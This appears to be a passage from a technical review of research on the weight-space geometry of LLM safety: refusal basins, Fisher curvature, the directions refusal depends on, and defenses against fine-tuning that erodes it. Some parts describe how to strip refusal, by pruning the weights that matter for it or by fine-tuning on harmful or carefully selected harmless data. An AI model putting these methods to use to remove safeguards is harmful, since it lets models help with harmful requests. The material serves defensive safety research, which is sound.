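Sampling more random directions hardly helps find the fragile ones. Suppose refusal depended on 100 directions in a model with 7 billion weights. On average, those directions would make up about one part in 70 million of a random step's squared length. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 random samples to show, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged within the basin. Refusal could still fail almost at once along a hundred other directions.

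### Directions that break refusal sooner

Chen and colleagues also used gradients to search for the worst direction, meaning the weight change that does the most damage. Performance on knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety all collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted, so fragility in the worst direction doesn't distinguish refusal from other abilities either.

Fine-tuning falls between the random case and the worst case. The table lists Euclidean distances in weight space from the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B.

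| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random change at the edge of the safety basin | 251 |
| To an official version for longer texts | 152 |
| To the base model, before chat and safety training | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, at two learning rates | 0.25 and 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.071 |

Training on harmful examples quickly destroyed the model's refusals and left its other abilities intact, yet it moved the weights only about 1/3,500 of the basin's radius. Chen and colleagues cite the fact that ordinary fine-tuning runs end inside this radius to support their claim that benign fine-tuning within the basin preserves earlier abilities. But the base model is inside it too. All the training that turned Qwen into a chat model, including whatever taught it to refuse, moved the weights about a tenth of the distance at which random changes begin to break the model. We can infer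 almost nothing about a particular direction from a radius measured in random directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) instead scores an update by how much of it lies along stiff directions.

The basin does give a guarantee for all directions, but a very weak one. Suppose one adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and the model still refuses 90% of harmful prompts on average. Chen and colleagues apply a known theorem which implies that, after any further move of length *D*, the average refusal rate under the same noise is at least

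Φ(1.28 − *D*/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At their basin size of σ = 0.003, the guaranteed rate falls to 50% at a distance of only 0.004. Noise of this size moves the model by 251 in total because it changes 7 billion weights at once, but a worst-case step can put its whole length into one direction. None of the fine-tuning runs in the table stays within the guarantee, as the researchers acknowledge.

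They also suggest a looser connection, that models more resistant to random noise forget less during fine-tuning. Their test used small language models without safety training. A training method that adds noise to the weights did best on both measures. But a form of dropout, which adds noise to the activations, is a counterexample. At the highest noise level, the dropout model had a loss of 4.97, against 7.41 for the standard model. Yet when the models were fine-tuned to equal distances on four data sets, the dropout model forgot more every time. After fine-tuning on web text, for example, its loss on the original data was 10.42, against 8.53 for the standard model.

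In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose a direction for its connection with safety. This alignment direction is a chat model's weights minus those of its base model. They obtained a harmful direction by fine-tuning on harmful data, then measured how far each model could move along either direction and still count as safe.

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
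|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues describe the result as a narrow safety basin, long in one direction and thin in another. It is unsurprisingly thin in the harmful direction, because they found that direction by training the model to comply. Its length in the other direction is harder to interpret, because they measure the largest safe change of either sign. Moving further from the base model extends the original training and might well preserve refusals. Moving the other way leads back to the base model, where Peng and colleagues found a much higher ASR for LLaMA2.

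They also argue that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.00063 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones. But two random directions in 7 billion dimensions should have a cosine of about 0.00001. A value of 0.0085 is typical of random directions in about 9,000 dimensions, so the researchers may have averaged over small groups of weights. If the cosines do cover the whole model, the harmful updates were less perpendicular to the alignment direction than expected by chance.

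Their defense penalizes any part of an update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. On Llama-2, with a tenth of the fine-tuning data harmful, it lowered the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% and left accuracy on the new task at 84.3%. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead did not help. But if the alignment direction is a single direction among billions, nearly all of any update is perpendicular to it. The first penalty then restricts almost the whole update and the second almost none of it, so the benefit could come from keeping the weights close to where they started. Testing a penalty of equal strength on all movement would show whether the alignment direction matters.

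## Whether safety has weight directions of its own

If refusal depended on a small set of weight directions that nothing else used, developers could protect it by freezing those directions during fine-tuning. For this to work, refusal must depend on few directions, those directions must matter much less for other abilities, and researchers must be able to find them from a sample of harmful prompts. Evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for the others, since refusal could depend on only ten directions that the model also needs for writing English.

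There is fairly good evidence that the directions are few in existing models. Guo and colleagues found that a handful of directions per weight matrix account for much of the curvature on refusals, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* reports a Fisher spectrum that falls off sharply. But *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces part of this concentration to training data in which the refusals all begin with the same words. When the refusals began in more varied ways, their effect on the activations spread over more directions, and removing a single activation direction was less effective at disabling refusal. So the number of directions depends partly on the training data, and developers may be able to increase it.

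### Weights that matter for refusal and little else

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made an early attempt to separate safety from other abilities. They gave every weight in two Llama 2 chat models two importance scores, one on harmful requests that the model refused and one on ordinary instructions. Each score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. It is the size of the weight times the size of the loss gradient with respect to it, averaged over examples. They then selected the weights that scored high on harmful requests but not on ordinary instructions.

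The remaining weights made up less than 3% of the total. Setting them to zero made the 7-billion-weight model comply with nearly all the harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Guessing would give about 37.5%, so a drop to 50% would erase about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Zeroing the weights still clearly damaged refusal more than accuracy. When the researchers instead removed the attention heads that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests, the model complied with fewer harmful requests at the same level of accuracy.

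Without the subtraction, removing the weights with the highest safety scores also ended refusal, but accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. The weights most important for refusal were evidently important for nearly everything else too.

The score treats weights one at a time, so it can miss combinations. In the earlier example, the loss is (*u*+*v*)² on ordinary text and (*u*−*v*)² on harmful prompts. Any such score rates both weights as equally important on both data sets, so subtracting one set of scores from the other leaves zero, even though harmful prompts constrain *u*−*v* and ordinary text does not. Wei and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with combinations of each matrix's outputs, and found that removing about 2.5% of these was enough to break refusal.

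Freezing the weights with the highest safety scores gave little protection. When the model was fine-tuned on ten harmless examples, freezing about two-thirds of the weights lowered the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, it lowered the rate only from 94% to 89%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. The unfrozen third, more than two billion weights, may also have still contained directions along which refusal was fragile.

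### What helpful and harmful training have in common

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied updates, the differences between a model's weights before and after training, in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each model, they computed the alignment update, which is the chat model's weights minus the base model's. They then fine-tuned the chat model separately on 20,000 math problems and on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers.

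A singular value decomposition splits the alignment update of each weight matrix into components ordered by size, and the largest components define a set of leading directions. The updates from harmful training and math training each had about the same share of their squared length in these directions as in an equal number of random directions. If the leading directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have moved the weights along them more than math training did.

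The part of an update in the alignment directions changed behavior more than the part in random directions. The table shows the results of keeping only the part in a quarter of the available directions. Each entry is the change in score as a share of the change from the full update, calculated from the researchers' published scores. Harm is a language model's rating of answers to harmful requests, and math is accuracy on word problems.

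| Model | Harm, alignment directions | Harm, random directions | Math, alignment directions | Math, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 20% | 35% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 46% | 19% | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 35% | 4% | 27% | 18% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 32% | 12% | 0% | 14% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions are simply the ones along which updates change behavior most, for better or worse. The table only partly supports this. In all five models, the alignment directions had a larger advantage over random ones for harm than for math, averaging about 25 percentage points for harm and 9 for math. The math figures are rough, since the published accuracies have only two decimal places and the largest Qwen model gained just seven points from the full update. But the alignment directions may matter somewhat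 more for safety than for math, though they are far from exclusive to safety.

In another experiment, a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was math. Removing the part of the update along the alignment directions made the model less harmful but also lowered its math accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harm about as much and lowered accuracy less.

The researchers also compared the updates with one another. For each of two updates, they took enough leading directions to account for a chosen share of its squared length. With these directions as the columns of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, the overlap is

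‖*Q*₁ᵀ*Q*₂‖² / min(*k*₁, *k*₂),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the numbers of directions and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Two random sets of 100 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.024.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The largest overlap was between the math and harmful updates, not between the harmful and alignment updates. To isolate safety training, Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on safe answers. The resulting update overlapped more with the math update than with the harmful one. They conclude that the dominant directions serve learning in general and that no distinct linear subspace for safety exists.

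### Whether the two results conflict

Both studies found that whatever matters most for refusal also matters for other abilities. They disagree about whether anything specific to safety remains outside the shared part, and the overlap measure is poorly suited for answering this. If two updates each have 100 leading directions and share 95 of them, their overlap is 0.95, even though each has five directions of its own. Wei and colleagues found a remainder about this small.

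The overlap also compares only the patterns that updates add to the output, and ignores the input patterns that trigger them. A simple change to a weight matrix has the form *ab*ᵀ, where *b* is the input pattern and *a* is the output pattern. Suppose math training adds *ab*ᵀ and harmful training adds *ac*ᵀ, with *b* and *c* perpendicular. The overlap is 1, but the two changes are perpendicular in weight space, and an input along *b* doesn't trigger the second change. It isn't clear how often this happens, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and math prompts also produce overlapping activations.

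Two updates can be perpendicular and still lie in the same subspace, as north and east do on a map. The overlap results are therefore compatible with Yang and colleagues' claim that harmful updates are nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction. An update also shows the direction in which training moved the weights, not how sharply the loss changes along that direction.

The evidence for a specific remainder has gaps too. Six multiple-choice tests can't rule out that the removed weights were useful for other tasks, such as translation or long-form writing. The remainder could also be different if the weights were changed slightly instead of set to zero.

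There is better evidence that safety can have its own weight directions if developers design the training to produce them. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) restricts safety training to weight changes that barely affect how the model processes general tasks. The model still became much safer, using only 40% of the safety data in a standard collection. Ordinary safety training has no such restriction, so it is unlikely to change the weights only in these directions.

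*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) suggests that safety and new tasks are hard to separate partly because of the choice of coordinates, and proposes rewriting the weights in a space where separating them is easier. That could help when the relevant directions are combinations of many weights, but no change of coordinates can separate two abilities that depend on exactly the same direction.

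### Whether different prompts lead to the same weights

Even if safety has its own directions, researchers might not be able to find them reliably. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied each of four published methods, including Wei and colleagues' scores, to ten sets of harmful prompts. They divided the number of weights selected with all ten sets by the number selected with at least one. A ratio of 1 would mean that every set led to the same weights.

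The gradient-based score described earlier gave agreement between 0.28 and 0.46, and a method that selects whole neurons (rows or columns of a weight matrix) gave 0.48 to 0.62. Removing everything that also mattered for ordinary instructions lowered the agreement, for example from 0.62 to 0.16 for neurons in Llama 2. The researchers could not reproduce the results of a method for locating safety in particular layers. They conclude that current techniques do not find a stable safety region.

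But requiring all ten sets to agree is a demanding standard. If the sets were equal in size, with 80% of each common to all ten and the other 20% found in no other set, the measure would be 0.8/(0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or about 0.29. It would also be about 0.29 if only 31% of each set were common to all ten and every other selected weight appeared in nine of them. A low value therefore doesn't show whether the common core is large or small, though comparing the sets in pairs would help distinguish the two cases.

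Some disagreement is also likely for reasons unrelated to safety. If many weights have nearly equal scores, a small change in the prompts can move them across the cutoff. If refusal depends on *u* − *v*, one set of prompts might select *u* and another *v*, even though both sets constrain the same direction. The held-out test described earlier would avoid both problems because it compares stiffness instead of lists of weights.

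Studies seem to agree more on coarser locations. Li and colleagues tested single weights and neurons, but *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied whole groups of weight matrices from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training. MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as attention weights on every benchmark of malicious requests. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that safety and general ability overlap less in MLPs than in attention layers. Some selections of MLP blocks worked better than all of them together, so the blocks' contributions don't simply add up.

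### Ranking directions by a ratio

One can look for specific directions by comparing curvatures directly. Let *F*ₕ be the Fisher matrix on harmful prompts and *F*ₒ the one on ordinary data. For a direction *v*, consider the ratio

ρ(*v*) = *v*ᵀ*F*ₕ*v* / *v*ᵀ(*F*ₒ + ε*I*)*v*.

It is large if a small step along *v* changes the model's predictions on harmful prompts much more than on ordinary data. The small positive number ε keeps the ratio finite along directions that ordinary data leave free. Setting the derivative to zero gives

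*F*ₕ*v* = ρ(*F*ₒ + ε*I*)*v*,

which is a generalized eigenvalue problem. Its solutions are the directions of interest, and each eigenvalue is the ratio for its direction.

In *CBD*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this equation for unlearning, which aims to stop a model from revealing particular information. They look for weight changes that alter predictions as much as possible on the data to forget, while limiting how much predictions change on the data to keep. They prove that the top *k* generalized eigenvectors are the best *k* directions for this. But they apply the method to a small helper model that detects questions about the unwanted information, so their results don't show whether refusals in a chat model have such directions. The use of the equation for refusal is constructed from the definitions, and no published work appears to have tested it.

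A two-weight example shows why neither Fisher matrix is enough by itself. Suppose that

*F*ₕ = [200, 20; 20, 5] and *F*ₒ = [99, 0; 0, 0],

where a semicolon separates the rows, and let ε = 1. The table compares three directions, each scaled to length 1 before computing the curvatures.

| Direction (*u*, *v*) | How to find it | Curvature, harmful | Curvature, ordinary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
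| (1, 0.1) | Stiffest on harmful prompts | 202 | 98 | 2.0 |
| (0, 1) | Sloppiest on ordinary data | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| (1, 20) | Largest ratio | 7.5 | 0.25 | 6.0 |

The stiffest direction on harmful prompts is also very stiff on ordinary data, so ordinary training would largely preserve it. The direction with the largest ratio of harmful-prompt curvature to ordinary-data curvature has less than a twenty-fifth of the stiffest direction's curvature on harmful prompts, so it would rank low in a list of the stiffest directions.

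The ratio is closely related to the cross-measurement described earlier, which samples weights on ordinary data and measures the loss on harmful prompts. If ε = 1/(τ*r*²) and Fisher matrices replace the Hessians, the expected rise in the harmful-prompt loss is the sum of the generalized eigenvalues divided by 2τ. The cross-measurement gives only this total, but the eigenvectors show which directions it comes from. In the example, the eigenvalues are 6 and 1, so one direction accounts for six-sevenths of the expected rise.

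This ε is also the threshold for which directions a learning coefficient estimate counts, and the result depends on its value. In the example, lowering ε to 0.01 raises the largest ratio to about 500. If ε is very large, the denominator is nearly the same in every direction, so the method again picks the direction that is stiffest on harmful prompts. Researchers would therefore need to try several values.

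Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*, show that a similar ratio can be useful in practice. To teach a new task without erasing old knowledge, they favor weight changes that respond strongly to the new task's data and weakly to text like the original training data. They use the covariances of each layer's inputs, which take much less computation than Fisher matrices. After fine-tuning on math, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1% on three sets of factual questions with their method and 17.7% with standard LoRA, compared with 25.1% before fine-tuning. They did not test refusal.

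As with the Fisher matrix alone, using a few hundred prompts keeps the calculation manageable, because Xie and colleagues' method needs only the inner products between gradients. But having so few prompts and so many weights can easily produce false positives. If gradients were random directions in a space of a million dimensions, 300 ordinary prompts would account for only 0.03% of the squared length of a new gradient. Every harmful prompt would then seem to have a direction of its own, as would any new ordinary prompt. Real gradients overlap more than random ones, but the problem remains. A fair test would find the directions with half of the prompts, compute their ratios on the other half, and compare the results with those from two batches of ordinary prompts.

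The ordinary data should also include the matched controls described earlier, including harmless questions that the model refuses. Without those questions, the directions with the largest ratios will probably be directions for refusing in general.

### Directions found without choosing the prompts first

Another approach is to break the network into parts and then check whether any of them matter only for harmful prompts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into components, each a direction in weight space. The method trains the components to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input, and each as simple as possible, meaning that it spans few layers and has low rank.

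For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the few components that contribute most and adjusts them to reproduce the original output. Braun and colleagues tested this on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stored more features than it had hidden dimensions, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread its functions over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all three with a small error. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network, which makes the method impractical for large models.

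*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) starts from an idea close to the data-refined learning coefficient: if a model has many free directions on all its training data, it probably has additional ones on any subset. For each input, the method computes the gradient of the divergence between the model's output on that input and its output on another input chosen at random. It then learns a set of weight directions so that each gradient can be approximately reconstructed from only a few of them.

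Requiring each input's gradient to be built from only a few directions can separate behaviors that a Fisher matrix mixes. Suppose half the inputs have gradients along *u* and the other half have equally long gradients along a perpendicular direction *v*. The Fisher matrix then has the same curvature in every direction of the plane containing *u* and *v*, so any perpendicular pair in that plane could be its eigenvectors. But only *u* and *v* allow each gradient to be written with a single direction.

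In a network that stored five features in two hidden dimensions, the method found five directions, one per feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between the features. When they moved the weights along one direction, the outputs changed mainly on inputs that contained the matching feature. Moving the weights along a direction specific to safety should likewise have large effects on harmful prompts and small ones elsewhere.

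*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) later reduced the compute needed for decomposition by replacing full-sized components with rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. A small second network predicts which pieces each input needs, and training removes random amounts of the others to check that the output stays the same. The method worked on the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones.

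In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Their method also searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage. This helps with backups that a scan of single components misses. If two pieces can each do the same job, the method can't treat both as unnecessary, because removing both would change the output.

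The decomposition had 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 were necessary at each token position. Running the model with only the necessary pieces raised its loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model had reached after a tenth of its training. The decomposition also failed under a longer search for damaging removals. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 25.3 after 160, while uniform guessing would give 10.8 or less. Pieces that seem irrelevant to ordinary text could therefore still damage the model's predictions on it when they change together.

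The model had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusal would get pieces of its own. Testing that would require a safety-trained model and training text with many more harmful requests than usual, because the researchers counted a piece as in use only if its average importance was above one in a million. Suppose a piece is essential for the first five tokens of every refusal, and one text in 10,000 contains a refusal. If each text is 512 tokens long, the piece's average importance would be about 0.98 in a million, just too low to count.

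## Whether measured stiffness predicts damage from fine-tuning

Stiff directions matter for fine-tuning only if training moves the weights along them. Springer and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this can happen even if the first training steps avoid those directions. They also test a score meant to predict how much damage a data set will do. Other researchers have used related geometry to rank training examples by risk or to keep a model refusing harmful requests.

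### Why unrelated training should be harmless

If refusal is stiff in only a few of a model's billions of weight directions, a random update has almost no component along them, as the earlier calculation showed. A random update the same size as the total weight change from an ordinary fine-tuning run should therefore barely affect refusal.

Benign fine-tuning damages refusal, even though it was expected not to. Springer and colleagues argue that the expectation fails because real updates follow the gradients of a particular task rather than being random, and because the Fisher matrix changes as the weights move.

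### How training can bend toward stiff directions

Let *F* be the safety Fisher at the starting weights *w*\*, *P* the projection onto its *d* stiffest directions, and *g* and *H* the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. Springer and colleagues define an Alignment Instability Condition with three parts (λ is a curvature here, not a learning coefficient):

1. Refusal is stiff in only a few directions. The top *d* eigenvalues of *F* are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most ε.
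2. Fine-tuning starts out nearly perpendicular to those directions, so ‖*Pg*‖ ≤ ε.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path toward them, so ‖*F*^(1/2)*PHg*‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

They treat training as a smooth slide downhill, where time *t* is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Near the start, the path is

*w*(*t*) − *w*\* = −*tg* + ½*t*²*Hg* + O(*t*³).

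The first term has almost no component along the stiff directions, but the second does. The distance moved in stiff directions therefore grows as *t*². The loss on refusals grows with the square of that distance, so it grows as *t*⁴.

For example, suppose the harmful-prompt loss is 5*v*² and the fine-tuning loss near the start is −*u* + 2*uv*. At *u* = *v* = 0, the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 0), so at first training changes only *u*. But the slope along *v* is 2*u*, so *v* starts to fall as *u* grows. After a short training time *t*, *v* is about −*t*² and the harmful-prompt loss is about 5*t*⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

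A developer who checked the first gradient would find nothing wrong. But removing the *v* component from every step would protect refusal completely in this example. Springer and colleagues warn that such projections fail unless developers keep updating them, but this is true only if the stiff directions rotate during training.

The theory fits one result from Guo and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on examples with little gradient conflict still broke refusal. But their measure of conflict compares the examples' gradients with those of harmful data, so a low value doesn't show that the update avoids the stiff directions.

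### Gaps in the derivation

The derivation assumes that the starting model already answers every relevant prompt ideally, so any change makes it worse. Real chat models sometimes comply with harmful requests, and a small weight change could improve them. Springer and colleagues give a weaker assumption in an appendix, but it still rules out a slope along which refusal could improve. The own-prediction loss would satisfy the assumption automatically, but the result would measure how far the answers change rather than how much worse they get.

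The fourth-power law also holds only in a limited window. The proof bounds the movement in stiff directions, weighted by *F*^(1/2), from below by

½γ*t*² − √λ₁ ε*t* − O(*t*³),

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of *F*. The first term exceeds the second only after *t* = 2√λ₁ ε/γ, yet *t* must also be small enough for the expansion to hold. If ε isn't small enough, no such window exists. Adding −0.1*v* to the fine-tuning loss in the example makes *v* about 0.1*t* − *t*². The harmful-prompt loss rises slightly, returns to zero at about *t* = 0.1, and only then takes off.

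Springer and colleagues state the final result as a loss of at least order λγ²*t*⁴. This counts the curvature twice, because γ already includes *F*^(1/2). Their appendix has γ²*t*⁴, without the λ. In the example, λ is 10 and γ is 2√10, so the bound γ²*t*⁴/8 gives the correct 5*t*⁴, while multiplying by λ would give 50*t*⁴. The extra factor is a constant for a fixed model, but it exaggerates how much the damage depends on sharpness.

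A more serious problem is the error in the quadratic formula for the loss, which can be as large as the cube of the distance moved. That distance grows in proportion to *t*, so the error can be of order *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ at early times. The proof therefore doesn't establish the fourth-power law, and the law fails if the harmful-prompt loss is changed to 5(*v* + *u*²)². The Fisher matrix at the start is the same, and all three parts of the condition still hold. But the path follows the curved valley *v* = −*u*² almost exactly, so the loss grows only as 5*t*⁸. At *t* = 0.1, that is about 1/10,000 of what the law predicts.

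In this case the stiff direction rotates as fast as the path bends. With 5(*v* − *u*²)² instead, the stiff direction rotates the other way, and the damage is four times the prediction. Springer and colleagues describe rotation as a minor correction, but in their appendix its effect grows as *t*², like that of the bending, so they have to assume the bending is stronger.

They don't measure how far stiff directions rotate in a real model. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) allows for this rotation in a theoretical bound, and reports an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.89 between consecutive fine-tuning updates. That similarity doesn't necessarily mean the path is fairly straight. If the updates are single optimizer steps, averaging past gradients with the common momentum setting of 0.9 would produce about the same similarity even if the gradients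 were pure noise.

Springer and colleagues also don't track the loss over training time or measure γ, so they haven't tested whether the loss grows as the fourth power of training time. They consider the second-order calculation too compute-intensive, but *Hg* is a single Hessian–vector product, which takes about as much compute as a few gradients. Averaging the squared inner products of *Hg* with the gradients on safe answers would give a good estimate of γ².

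If safety behavior fails suddenly after several fine-tuning steps that looked harmless, that is weak evidence for the law, because the attack success rate also jumps when the refusal margin shrinks steadily to zero.

### The Overlap Score

The experiments test a simpler idea, that a fine-tuning update does more damage if more of it lies along stiff directions. For each weight matrix, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers. They used a random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers and built an empirical Fisher matrix *F* from the results. With δ as the weight change from fine-tuning and *R* as the projection, the Overlap Score is

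(*R*δ)ᵀ*F*(*R*δ).

They fine-tuned two small chat models on seven data sets. A language model then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
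| Math problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When all the weights could change, bad advice and harmful answers scored clearly higher than the first three data sets. The selected Alpaca examples, which earlier researchers had chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, did much more damage to Llama than random Alpaca examples did, but their Overlap Score didn't clearly stand out. Springer and colleagues suggest this was because the random projection was too noisy or Alpaca is too varied.

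This exception matters because the selected examples are the only highly damaging set in the Llama experiment that contains nothing objectionable. A content filter might catch bad medical advice, so a geometric score would be most useful on harmless-looking data, where this one failed. The math problems raise a similar doubt, because they damaged Qwen almost as much as the bad advice did, yet Springer and colleagues group them with the benign sets that had low overlap. If the math problems did score low, their score matched their benign label better than it matched the damage they caused.

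Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to the damage. One suggested reason is that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which makes the original Fisher matrix a poor predictor of the damage.

The successes could also partly reflect the size of the updates. Doubling an update quadruples its score, whatever its direction. The projection also rewards size, because it gives even an update perpendicular to every safety gradient a score of about ‖δ‖² tr(*F*)/4,096. True overlap exceeds this background only if the typical cosine between the update and the safety gradients is above about 1/64. The score can be computed without the projection, as the average of 100 squared inner products, one for each safe answer. Dividing that average by ‖δ‖² would show whether direction predicts anything that size does not.

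The score also doesn't distinguish updates that strengthen refusal from those that weaken it, since reversing δ leaves it unchanged. Computing it requires a completed fine-tuning run, and by then a developer could give the model harmful prompts and count the refusals. Predicting damage from the data alone would require estimating the update first.

### Sharp or flat

Springer and colleagues describe aligned models as sitting in a region of sharp curvature. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made refusals about a hundred times flatter by their measure. The two studies measured different properties, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

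Springer and colleagues looked at how fast the eigenvalues fall off in released chat models, but didn't compare models before and after safety training. Guo and colleagues compared the size of the largest eigenvalue. Dividing every eigenvalue by 100 would make a model much flatter without changing how concentrated its curvature is. The Overlap Score experiment also used only 100 answers, which guarantees some concentration.

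The labels differed too. Guo and colleagues used written refusals from the dataset the model had just trained on. The safe answers in BeaverTails came from elsewhere and aren't necessarily refusals, so large gradients on them might only mean that the model would have phrased its answers differently.

The flattening is still a problem for the theory, because the flatter model lost most of its refusals. If fine-tuning took the same path through weight space, a hundredfold lower Fisher matrix should mean a hundredfold lower loss. This may be because the loss is flat around a confident refusal and becomes sharper as the refusal weakens, which fits the earlier two-outcome calculation. Neither study measured curvature while refusals were failing, which is when the starting Fisher matrix would become misleading.

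### Scoring individual training examples

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, look for dangerous examples using directions from training runs rather than from curvature. They fine-tune a chat model on 3,000 unsafe examples and call the resulting weight change the danger direction. A second run on preferences for safe answers gives a safety direction. An example's risk score is how far its first gradient step points along the danger direction, minus how far it points along the safety direction. They scale the step to length 1 in each weight matrix, because otherwise examples with short answers get inflated scores.

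Benign fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B moved the weights steadily along the danger direction, but safety fell unevenly. As the movement grew from 0 to 6, a reward model's safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4. The rating later dropped below 1, even though the movement had slowed. The researchers therefore measure directional sensitivity, the change in the safety rating per unit of movement along a direction. This is similar to stiffness along a single direction, but it is a slope in measured behavior rather than a curvature.

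They computed the risk scores at weight settings where sensitivity is high. To test the scores, they ranked the examples in a data set by risk, took five groups of 1,000 from the highest risk to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. For Qwen on Dolly, with a danger direction from BeaverTails, the attack success rates from the highest-risk group to the lowest were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. When they computed the scores at a less sensitive setting, the gap between the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups fell from 68.7 to 37.3 percentage points.

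The attack success rate fell at every step from the riskiest group to the safest in 10 of 12 tests, which covered three models, two data sets and two danger directions. The gap between those two groups averaged 49.9 points, compared with 43.8 for a ranking by a reward model that uses only the examples. Most of the advantage came from the BeaverTails direction, which averaged 55.3. The other direction averaged 44.5, hardly better than the reward model, though the reward model ordered the middle groups much less reliably.

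Wang, Zhang and colleagues normally used the most sensitive checkpoint from a trial fine-tuning run. In three of the 12 tests, they report switching to a lower-ranked checkpoint because the most sensitive one's scores didn't consistently predict the damage. The scores may therefore do worse on a new data set than they did in these tests, because the damage won't yet be known and can't guide the choice of checkpoint.

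The evidence that the directions themselves matter is also limited. Moving the weights along the danger direction made all three models less safe, but this largely repeats the harmful training that produced the direction. For Qwen on Dolly, using only the danger direction kept most of the gap, at 64.5 points, while using only the safety direction gave a gap of 20.9 points. A stronger control would use a direction from fine-tuning on unrelated harmless data.

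Scores from Llama also worked for Qwen, and vice versa. The two models don't share a weight space, so the scores must capture something about the examples that doesn't depend on directions in one model's weights. The researchers' first-order approximation suggests that, apart from scaling, an example's score roughly measures how much more probable its answer is under the harmfully trained model than under the safety-trained one. One could compare those two probabilities directly, without any weight geometry.

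### Repairing refusal with task curvature

Bach and colleagues try to restore refusal after fine-tuning. They look for a weight change that makes harmful text less probable but preserves performance on the new task. Their update is

δ = *H*⁻¹*g*,

where *H* is mainly the Hessian on the task data and *g* is the gradient of the loss on harmful text. If the task has curvature 10 in *u* and 0.1 in *v*, and *g* is (1, 1), the update moves *v* a hundred times as far as *u*. The method thus uses curvature to protect the task and the gradient to find what to change. It doesn't need refusal to have stiff directions of its own.

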